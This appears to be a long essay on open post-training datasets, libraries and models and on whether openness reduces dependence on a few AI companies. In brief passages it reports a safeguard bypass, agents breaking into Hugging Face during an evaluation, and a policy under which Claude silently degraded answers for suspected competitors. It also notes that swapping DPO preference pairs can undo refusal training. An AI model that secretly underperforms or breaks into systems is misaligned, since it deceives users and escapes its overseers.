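By late 2023, open projects were using GPT-4 to judge answers, which was faster than relying on volunteers. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains GPT-4's scores for four model-written answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face used it in *Zephyr* (2023). They tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Mistral on generated dialogues and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, all within a few hours and without hiring a labeller. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size, scored 6.86. GPT-4 judged both the training data and the test, which probably raised Zephyr's score. The team trained Zephyr only to be helpful and did not address harmful outputs.

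NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use human judgments. The second version, from 2024, has only about 10,000 pairs of answers, but paid annotators rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these ratings can therefore learn to distinguish an answer's length from its quality, whereas a simple ranking would mix the two. The third version, from 2025, has over 40,000 comparisons and covers more languages and programming tasks. NVIDIA allows commercial use of both versions.

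Once several public datasets were available, developers needed a way to compare the reward models trained on them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published RewardBench in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model's result is the share of items where it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Some items test whether the model scores a refusal above a dangerous answer, and others whether it scores a real answer above a needless refusal. NVIDIA's reward model, trained on the second HelpSteer dataset, topped the leaderboard with 92%. In 2025 Ai2 replaced the benchmark with a harder one, where the model must pick one good answer out of four, and scores fell by about 20 points on average.

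Ai2's Tülu 3, from late 2024, combined these pieces into a published recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Its three steps are instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Ai2 later applied the recipe to the 405-billion-parameter Llama and reported that the result beat Meta's own assistant version on many standard benchmarks. On Ai2's set of safety tests, the two scored about the same and GPT-4o scored higher than both. This is good evidence that an outside group can do post-training at the size of a 2024 frontier model, although Ai2 ran the tests itself. Ai2 is also a well-funded institute with a large staff, so the result doesn't show that outside groups in general could do the same.

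### Training libraries after trlX

TRL, a small library begun in 2019, first inspired CarperAI's trlX and has outlasted it. Hugging Face maintains TRL, which supports both PPO and DPO.

Training larger models required a different library design. Early libraries put all four of PPO's models on the same chips, which left little memory for generating text. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenRLHF* that generation took about 80% of the training time. Their library puts the four models on separate chips and uses specialized software to generate text. It ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a version of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat that they had carefully tuned. They give a configuration that runs PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 A100 chips and list a 7-billion-parameter model as feasible on four gaming cards.

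In their timings, a 70-billion-parameter model took about 75 minutes to work through 1,024 prompts on 32 chips. Hu and colleagues used 80,000 prompts to train a 7-billion-parameter model. At the measured rate, a run of that size would take the larger model about four days, and a university group could afford to rent the chips for that long once or twice.

To test the library, its developers trained a reward model on about 200,000 comparisons from three public sources, including OpenAssistant. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model beat the supervised model 63.5% of the time and the DPO model beat it 60.1% of the time, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. Preference learning clearly helped, but 160 test prompts are too few to show that PPO is better than DPO.

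Companies wrote much of this free software. OpenRLHF's contributors include employees of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance also released verl, which developers now widely use for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

### How the strongest fully open model was trained

K2-Horizon, which the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released in September 2026, is probably the strongest fully open model. The largest of its six versions has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's capability index, 30 points above its predecessor, K2-V2, according to a post by the firm that 24/7 Wall St. reprinted in *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). K2-V2 had been among the best fully open models a year earlier.

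*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Across the whole model family, language models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data. The K2 team chose the settings in advance from experiments on small models, because a mistake at full size would have wasted most of the budget.

A middle stage added 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. It raised the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000 and introduced records of agents carrying out tasks, which many developers reserve for post-training.

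Post-training began with reinforcement learning on five copies of the model, each in a different area: search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or instruction following combined with abstention (declining to answer). The copies acted in a sandbox or with a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had learned. Finally, supervised training on about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations fixed gaps that tests had revealed, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and supervised training took 8.6.

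This reverses the order of the pipeline that OpenAI made standard, where supervised tuning comes first. The main training signal comes from programs that check whether a task succeeded, and the flagship never learns from comparisons between answers. The team did use preference pairs to fix two of its small models, which had started to repeat themselves endlessly after long training on agent tasks. It collected examples of the loops and briefly trained the models to prefer other continuations.

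The release is less complete for alignment than for pretraining. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a Reuters story, reported on launch day that the data came with the models. A day later, KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the promised training data were still missing. By November the team had listed 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data for download. For the middle stage and post-training, it offers the software pipelines that made the data. Outsiders can use them to produce similar data, but pipelines that sample text from a language model won't produce the same text again.

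Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is smaller, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but it comes with the actual post-training files and has a full preference-learning stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines built from the same base model: "Think", which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and "Instruct", which answers directly. Both go through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) adds that the Instruct models also go through Think's first tuning stage, because this improved their mathematics and code without making their answers longer.

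The Instruct recipe has about 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Anthropic published a similar number of comparisons, 160,000, in 2022. About 35,000 of the recipe's pairs teach the model to follow precise instructions, 30,000 come from WildChat, 26,000 concern science, and 10,000 cover multi-turn conversations. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. It is a partial substitute for the usage logs that companies keep private, although it shows how people used someone else's assistant.

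Ai2 built its preference pairs with Delta Learning, which matches a preferred answer from a stronger model with a rejected one from a weaker model, so nobody has to rank answers by hand. The model being trained learns from the difference between the two, so the preferred answer can be useful even if it isn't excellent. Ai2 also adjusted the lengths of the answers so that the model wouldn't learn to write overly long ones.

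### What these recipes cost

Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. If post-training used the whole cluster for those 9 days, it cost about $440,000. Prime Intellect's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious reinforcement learning run therefore looks about right for a model of this size.

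The $2.75 million leaves out data generation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that Ai2 also used about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to write and filter data for post-training. The whole 56-day run took 1.4 million chip-hours. Frontier's chips are slower and nobody published a price for the time, so the two numbers can't simply be added. But even at 50 cents per chip-hour, the generated data would have cost another $2.45 million, more than five times the estimate for post-training. A group without access to a public supercomputer would need to pay for that computing or reuse Ai2's files, which are probably the most valuable part of the release for anyone who wants to align another model.

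The base model of K2-Horizon's flagship may have cost about $5 million to train, based on a rough comparison with Olmo 3. Training computation grows with active parameters times tokens, which is 23.6 billion × 17 trillion for K2-Horizon and 32 billion × 5.8 trillion for Olmo 3, so K2-Horizon needed about 2.2 times as much. Olmo's 47 days cost about $2.3 million at Ai2's assumed price. K2-Horizon's true cost could be much higher, since models that activate only some of their parameters often use chips less efficiently. The estimate also excludes failed experiments, staff and the generation of 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

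The final supervised stage used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the number used in the earlier stages. By the same arithmetic, it cost around $100,000 in computation. An outsider who starts from the published base model can avoid the $5 million cost of the earlier stages, but would still need demonstrations as good as the K2 team's.

### Comparison with other models

Ai2 tested Olmo 3.1 Think, a December 2025 update with more reinforcement learning, against open-weight models of similar size. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two chat answers is better. IFEval and IFBench measure whether a model follows precise instructions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

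| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | not given | 75.6 | 65.5 |
| IFEval | 93.8 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| IFBench | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 22.9 |
| GPQA | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 45.0 |

Olmo was the best of these four at following instructions and at mathematics, but it trailed Qwen 3 on chat and science. Ai2 estimates that Qwen 3 trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo's 31-point lead over Qwen on IFBench calls for some caution, because Ai2 researchers devised that benchmark and the training data contain many examples of precise instructions. High AlpacaEval scores evidently reflect a pleasant style more than competence, much as the chat rating did for OpenAssistant's Falcon. The older Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.9 on AlpacaEval, higher than every other model Ai2 tested, though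 it solved only 13% of the AIME problems.

The K2 team compared its flagship, K2-Horizon, with four open-weight models released around the same time and two variants of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6. On a test of using software tools, K2-Horizon scored 65.3, ahead of all four open-weight models and GPT-5.6 Terra but slightly behind GPT-5.6 Luna. It beat both GPT-5.6 variants on a simulated banking task. Its main weakness was expert-level science. The K2 team ran these tests itself, and they measure only capability. The closed models in the comparison were also not OpenAI's strongest. Artificial Analysis independently gave K2-Horizon a score of 47, but the firm changed its index four days later, so that score can't be compared with later scores for other models.

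There is good evidence that fully open models come close to other open models in helpfulness and following instructions, but little evidence that they do in refusing harmful requests. Ai2's main comparison for Olmo 3.1 covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but not refusals. The K2 team ran its own safety evaluations, one for chat and one for agents, and audited its models for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). These tests are useful, but they can't replace outside testing like the work AISI and CAISI have done on Chinese open-weight models.

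### What outsiders have reproduced and learned

Several research groups have rerun parts of Ai2's recipes. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies whether one can detect which texts a model has seen in post-training, repeated all three stages on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with the published data. Its DPO stage ran on eight chips. *Alignment Pretraining* applied Olmo 3's instruction tuning and DPO to its own models but left out the reinforcement learning.

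Repeating a training run exactly is harder. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), another study of traces that training data leave behind, used Ai2's own scripts for OLMo 2, the previous generation, and compared its settings with Ai2's public log. One setting differed in the supervised stage, where Ai2 had summed the errors over tokens and the study averaged them. The study also had to start from a different model, because Ai2's logged run began from a checkpoint that isn't public. Without the public log, as with a closed model or one that has only open weights, the researchers couldn't have known that their version departed from the original.

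All these reruns involved post-training small models. They show that the recipes work when other people use them, which no one can verify for Claude or GPT-6, but they don't independently confirm the scores of the 32-billion or 375-billion-parameter models.

Open projects have also published results about alignment that the large companies had not. The clearest early example concerns the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that sometimes follows alignment training. OpenAI had reported such a loss but hadn't published results for reinforcement learning on its own. Anthropic, which didn't use a supervised stage first, had reported small gains for large models. Havrilla and colleagues compared supervised tuning, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and the two together on a 20-billion-parameter model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the base model scored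 72%, compared with 51% after supervised tuning, 53% after supervised tuning and then PPO, and 62% after PPO alone. On trivia questions, the base model scored 26%, the supervised model 4%, and the model with PPO alone 23%.

They concluded that the tax comes mainly from the supervised stage. The numbers support this, although PPO alone still lowered the LAMBADA score by ten points. Some of the collapse on trivia may also come from format, if a model tuned for dialogue answers in a full sentence when the test expects a single name. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have known all this, but outsiders could learn it only when someone ran the experiment in public.

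Access to intermediate versions lets researchers see at which stage of training a change appeared. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes the way models read out what they represent. The researchers could compare Google's open-weight Gemma only before and after post-training, but they could follow the change through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the 2026 version of the Swiss public model. *Alignment Pretraining* looks at an earlier stage and argues that discussion of AI in the training text can itself make a model behave in a more or less aligned way. Researchers can examine that only if they know, and preferably control, what text the base model was trained on.

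Publishing training data also helps researchers avoid false discoveries. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open experiments on reinforcement learning start from open-weight models whose earlier training data are secret. If those data contained the test questions, the model may only be recalling answers. Other researchers have found that meaningless rewards can then appear to work as well as correct ones. Ai2 therefore released versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and removed any reinforcement learning data that overlapped with data from earlier stages. An improvement in these models is much more likely to come from the training method.

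Newer open work is moving towards agents. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 began a week of fully open releases that covered model training, research agents and models that handle images. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes one of them, a research agent with 4 billion parameters that learned entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2 also released the framework that generates those environments, so other groups can build their own without paying for live web searches or buying tasks from the vendors that supply the large labs.

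## The argument that open infrastructure reduces dependence on a few companies

Supporters of open models often argue that openness spreads the ability to build well-behaved AI. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Alignment capability is concentrated in a few companies.
2. This concentration is harmful.
3. Open infrastructure (public weights, training software, preference data and evaluations) gives other people the capability.
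4. Those people use it to produce aligned models, or knowledge about alignment, that would otherwise be missing.

If all four premises are true, open infrastructure does some good that closed development would not. But none of the premises concerns misuse, so a particular release could still do more harm than good.

Strong evidence for the third premise also weakens the first, because the better open infrastructure works, the less concentrated the capability is. The argument is more consistent if the first premise describes a world without open infrastructure, where outsiders have only what companies choose to sell them.

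### The July 2026 open letter

On July 24, 2026, a coalition led by NVIDIA and Microsoft set out much of this argument in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3 a week earlier, which prompted policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). In early August, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*, and Microsoft later closed the list at more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, and it published its own position instead.

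The signatories present concentration as a safety problem. They write that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that restricting advanced AI to a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many more people examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

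The claim that open weights improve safety comes without data and rests on a comparison with open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison is imperfect. A programmer who finds a bug in public code can point to the faulty line and send out a correction. Nobody can find a model's dangerous tendency by reading through its weights. A tester may discover one by using the model, but someone then has to retrain the model, and copies already in use stay unchanged.

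Many signatories would also make money from open models. Shepard observes that wider adoption of AI would raise sales of NVIDIA's chips. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, provide about 70% of NVIDIA's revenue. Some of those customers are designing their own chips. Ellerbroek argues that if competition makes models cheap, more of the money spent on AI goes to chipmakers. AMD and Intel, which also signed, would gain in the same way. CoreWeave and Amazon rent out the machines that run open models, and companies such as Uber and Spotify could pay less for AI. A few signatories, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI, have less obvious commercial reasons.

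The signatories could still be right, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, has commercial interests too. But the letter doesn't mention alignment, and it is better evidence that hundreds of companies want cheap, adaptable models than that releasing weights makes AI safer.

### Is the capability concentrated?

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* makes the case for open infrastructure by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Technologies such as electricity arrived before any digital giants existed, but AI is developing when a few companies already dominate the digital economy and can use their resources to control it.

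This shows that money and computing power are concentrated, but not necessarily that the ability to align models is. Tülu 3 and K2-Horizon came from outside the largest technology companies, and several Chinese companies post-train very large models. The first premise is probably false for models as capable as the best of 2024.

The argument is much more plausible at the frontier. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and notes that universities have almost no access to such systems. Outsiders can't practise aligning these models without obtaining them. The strongest open-weight models reduce this problem as long as their developers keep releasing them.

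### Single points of failure

The second premise combines several harms, which need different remedies. The simplest is that a service many people rely on can break. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, mentions that ChatGPT had its second outage in three days in early September. A company running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected, but those machines can fail too, and the company has to employ someone to repair them.

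A shared flaw in behaviour is more serious than an outage. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a school all use assistants built on one closed model that gives in when a user claims to be a system administrator. Anyone who discovers the trick can use it against all three. Similarly, if two hundred firms fine-tune the same open model, most of their assistants may inherit the weakness, so the number of firms offers little protection. A variety of independently trained models helps. Open infrastructure adds to this variety when groups such as Ai2 train their own base models, but much less when everyone adapts a single model such as Kimi.

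### Withdrawn access

The clearest recent case began on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, so it disabled both models for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

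The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Firms with only American staff lost access too. Some may not have known they depended on Fable, because tools can switch to the newest model automatically.

Customers with an open-weight model on their own machines could have kept working throughout the episode. But Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, also stayed available, and OpenAI and Google sold competing ones. For ordinary customers, this is a reason to have a second supplier, and an open-weight model is one option.

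The consequences for alignment may have been worse. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, presumably including some who tested and repaired the models' safeguards. If only a few companies can align frontier models, one government letter can remove part of that ability overnight. But officials acted because they believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. If they were right to worry, it was an advantage that Fable was closed and could be switched off.

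OpenAI used the same kind of power in its dispute with Cursor, a popular programming tool. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on November 12 and would provide no new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated those terms. OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that access to models has become a tool of competition.

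OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended the deadline and announced a new agreement on December 2, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the GPT-6 models, and SpaceX has accepted stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. The case is therefore weak evidence of harm, but better evidence of bargaining power, since OpenAI obtained stricter terms after threatening to withdraw its models.

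An ordinary product retirement affects alignment more directly than either dispute. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its programming interface on December 11, 2026. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A clinic that had spent months teaching one of these models to handle distressed patients carefully would keep its training examples but lose the model, and would have to train and test a replacement, possibly at a higher price. For GPT-5 mini, the smaller version, OpenAI recommends a successor that costs four times as much per input token. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can keep using the result for as long as suitable hardware exists.

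### Claims that outsiders cannot check

During the Fable suspension, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It also said that testers, including AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. With the model offline, customers and independent researchers couldn't repeat the demonstration and judge the danger for themselves.

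Open weights would have solved only part of this problem, because they would have let researchers test the model but not the service that Anthropic sold. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, which suggests that at least some of those safeguards are outside the weights. To test the service, researchers would also have needed access to the safeguards, which a company can grant to chosen testers without publishing anything.

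Konwinski describes a more troubling example, in which Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed Claude's answers to silently become worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Someone using Claude to write or judge preference data could have received poor data without knowing why, and then trained a worse assistant on it. If Claude had openly refused, they would at least have known to look elsewhere. Konwinski objects more broadly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

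Only the user can alter a downloaded model's file, so the company that released it can't later change how that copy behaves. The model could still contain a hidden tendency from its original training, which a user with only the weights may not find.

### Konwinski's research commons

The third premise, that open infrastructure gives others the capability, is partly true. Outsiders can post-train very large models, but they still lack feedback from real use and money for big experiments. Konwinski accepts that openness alone won't remove these limits. He proposes a research commons that would pool staff, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it together.

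Konwinski bases his optimism on the internet. Vint Cerf helped design protocols that any network could use, and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web that anyone could build on, so companies could start without asking an incumbent for permission. Konwinski sees the opposite happening in AI and calls it a "permissioned frontier". He also argues that safety depends on outsiders being able to find and correct mistakes, as they do in medicine and aviation.

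The analogy leaves out a large difference in cost. Once someone has written a protocol, any number of networks can use it for almost nothing. Each new frontier model needs its own enormous training run, so a commons would need new money every year. Konwinski admits that a commons could never match the largest laboratories' budgets, but he hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards new methods. DPO is a fairly good example of the kind of method he hopes for.

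A commons would also have to decide whose experiments get to use its machines. Researchers would need permission from a committee instead of a company, which may well be an improvement, but the essay doesn't explain who would choose the committee. Konwinski also has a stake in the question, since he co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the July letter.

### Widder, Whittaker and West's critique

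The strongest objection to the third premise is that open infrastructure moves dependence to other suppliers rather than ending it. Widder, Whittaker and West develop this objection in detail in *Open (For Business)* (2023). The paper predates most of the models discussed here, but its main argument doesn't depend on which model is currently best.

The paper first argues that companies apply the word "open" to very different kinds of release, often as marketing. Its later version in Nature, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that people wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI. A programmer with a laptop can rebuild and change most free software, but rebuilding a large language model also requires data, human labour and a great deal of computing power.

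Widder and colleagues argue that openness, at its fullest, lets outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and build on it. It doesn't give them the resources to train a large model from scratch or serve it to millions of people. Those resources are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

Large companies can also profit from openness and use it to strengthen their position. PyTorch, for example, began at Meta, and TensorFlow began at Google. When developers learn a company's software, they improve it without pay, and their work fits easily into that company's systems. Companies can also cite their open projects when they argue against regulation. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power, and that companies can use the language of openness to increase it.

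Defenders of open models have a good reply on alignment. A group that wants an assistant to behave well for its own users needs to inspect, reuse and change a model, but it doesn't need to train a base model or serve millions of people. Widder and colleagues grant that openness provides those benefits. They aim their critique at claims that openness creates real competition in AI as a whole, and it is much stronger against those.

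A second reply is that newer projects at Ai2 and the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi have trained capable models from scratch, outside the largest technology companies, and published most of what went into them. But Ai2 used a government supercomputer to make its training data, and the Abu Dhabi institute could pay for a very large training run. More organisations can now do this, but only a few that are rich or have public support, which is roughly what Widder and colleagues would predict.

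A third reply is that open releases can fail to remove concentration without making it worse. If nobody released weights, outsiders would depend on the same chipmakers and cloud companies, and on closed model developers as well. To show that openness increases concentration, a critic has to show that companies gain more control from a release than outsiders do. That could be true of a training library that locks its users in, but it is less plausible for a weights file that anyone can run on a rival company's machines.

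### Weights, chips and the purchase of Hugging Face

Many open projects, including Zephyr and Tülu 3, start from a company's weights and depend on its next release to keep up. Fully open base models reduce this dependence somewhat, because another group can study the recipe and train a successor if it can find the money.

Chips are harder to replace. NVIDIA has the largest share of the market for AI chips, but AMD sells competing hardware, including the chips in the Frontier supercomputer, and Google designs its own chips with Broadcom. Someone who rents chips from one cloud company can switch to another, but has to pay for the move and may have to adapt their software.

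NVIDIA's influence also extends to software. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, which maintains an open-source program that helps run supercomputers. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, some specialists worried about losing access, and NVIDIA promised to keep the software open. Anyone can copy the code, but open code loses much of its value when nobody maintains it, as CarperAI's abandoned trlX library shows.

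In the largest such purchase, NVIDIA announced on September 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and maintains the TRL library. Estrada (2026) calculates that the price is about 86 times the company's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that NVIDIA is paying mainly for Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI. NVIDIA expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a basic distribution point for AI.

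NVIDIA promises that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and work with every kind of chip. It calls itself the largest contributor to the site, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Those are only about 0.02% of the site's models and 0.05% of its datasets, but an owner could influence what developers use by making its own chips the easiest choice or showing some models more prominently than others. It could also learn from private download figures. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Axios that NVIDIA would see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the trade press did.

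A small group might use TRL to train a model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer preference data, rent NVIDIA chips, and publish the result on Hugging Face. It would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would rely on NVIDIA for data and chips and on Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, for software and hosting. This is the strongest form of the objection. However, most of these steps have substitutes. Other sites can host the same files, other libraries run DPO, and other public datasets exist. Switching would be inconvenient but probably not disastrous, unless the group needs a great many chips.

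Hugging Face is also a single point of failure. In July 2026, a few weeks before the sale, OpenAI's agents broke into it during an evaluation. People who had already downloaded models could keep running them, but anyone who relies on the site for new files, or for assurance that nobody has tampered with them, is exposed to its security problems.

The next table compares what suppliers can take away.

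| What an outsider relies on | What the supplier can stop | What the outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model used through its developer's service | All use of the model | Prompts, records and test results |
| A fine-tuned version of a closed model | All use, including of the outsider's changes | The training examples |
| Downloaded open weights | Future versions, or generous licences for them | The present model and any changes to it |
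| Rented chips | Further work on those chips | Any weights and data stored elsewhere |
| A hosting site | New uploads and downloads | Files already copied |
| A closed model that writes or judges training data | New data | Data already made, subject to contract |

Outsiders who build on open weights still depend on whoever supplies future weights, but this dependence is milder than relying on a service. A supplier that stops releasing weights slows outsiders down but doesn't take away what they have already built.

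### Training on the outputs of closed models

Open projects have also relied on closed models for their training data. The trlX experiments used text from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, although the library was meant to free outsiders from dependence on the large laboratories. UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train Zephyr, consists of GPT-4's judgements.

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The strong model can also judge answers, so that the weaker one learns its preferences. Both methods are much cheaper than paying experts. They also pass on the stronger model's habits, including what it refuses and how it phrases refusals, so a supposedly independent assistant ends up with some of the original company's choices about good behaviour.

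OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google have similar rules, and OpenAI says that xAI's are much like its own. Whether a free assistant from a university "competes" with ChatGPT is open to interpretation. A contract also generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who downloads a dataset that others made with GPT-4 may not be bound by OpenAI's terms. A company's quickest remedy is usually to close the customer's account.

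These rules became the subject of a political dispute in 2026. Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" to train cheaper models on Claude's answers. According to Axios, critics replied that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic was badly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. The signatories of the July letter also defended distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and asked the government to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through narrower laws and contracts. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

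Both sides object to some extraction from closed models, and they disagree mainly about how broad the rules should be. OpenAI signed a letter praising distillation, although its own terms forbid customers to use it against OpenAI. A month later, it cited xAI's breach of those terms as a reason to leave Cursor. These positions are consistent if OpenAI thinks distillation is acceptable only with the provider's agreement, but outsiders gain little from distillation if they need permission to use it.

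The strength of this argument depends largely on how much open models owe to closed ones. If Anthropic's accusation is accurate, some of the strength of Chinese open-weight models comes from Claude, and a successful crackdown might slow their progress. No public figures show how large that contribution is. Open projects can also get data from people, as OpenAssistant and HelpSteer did. A strong open-weight model can now write the preferred answers for a method like Olmo 3's, though the project then depends on an open developer instead of a closed one.

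### Do more capable people mean more aligned models?

The fourth premise depends on what people do with the capability. Someone who can align a model may not want to, may care about only one kind of good behaviour, or may do it badly. Even a well-aligned model has little effect if nobody uses it.

Open projects have often trained models only to be helpful, as trlX's dialogue experiment and Zephyr did. These examples show that having the tools isn't enough to produce an aligned model. They don't show that outsiders are careless in general, because both were research projects with limited aims.

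Commercial incentives can discourage safety training too. Anthropic says that many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. A firm could attract those users by fine-tuning an open model to refuse less, but some of the refusals it removes would be useful. Developers can use the same tools to train a model to refuse or to comply. If a file of preference pairs favours refusals, a developer can swap the preferred and rejected answers, and the same DPO run will teach the model to comply.

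Open tools can also increase the number of aligned models while reducing their share of all models. Suppose ten companies each offer an assistant, and nine of the assistants have had safety training. Open tools then allow another 190 groups to each offer one, 51 of them with safety training. The number of assistants with safety training rises from 9 to 60, but their share falls from 90% to 30%. Whether the public is better off depends on which assistants people use and what the other 140 can do. If most of the 140 are hobby projects with very limited capabilities, the lower share matters little. If they can write working exploits, a few popular ones could do more harm than all the assistants with safety training do good.

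The claim that open infrastructure reduces dependence on a few companies is easier to defend for knowledge than for models. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries, they started from a model that CarperAI had tuned with the trlX library. They could have tuned one themselves, so the library mainly saved them work. But they needed a model whose weights they could train and whose output probabilities they could read, and a company that sells only finished answers provides neither. Meta later used DPO for Llama 3, so a method that university researchers had tested on open models helped a large company train its own.

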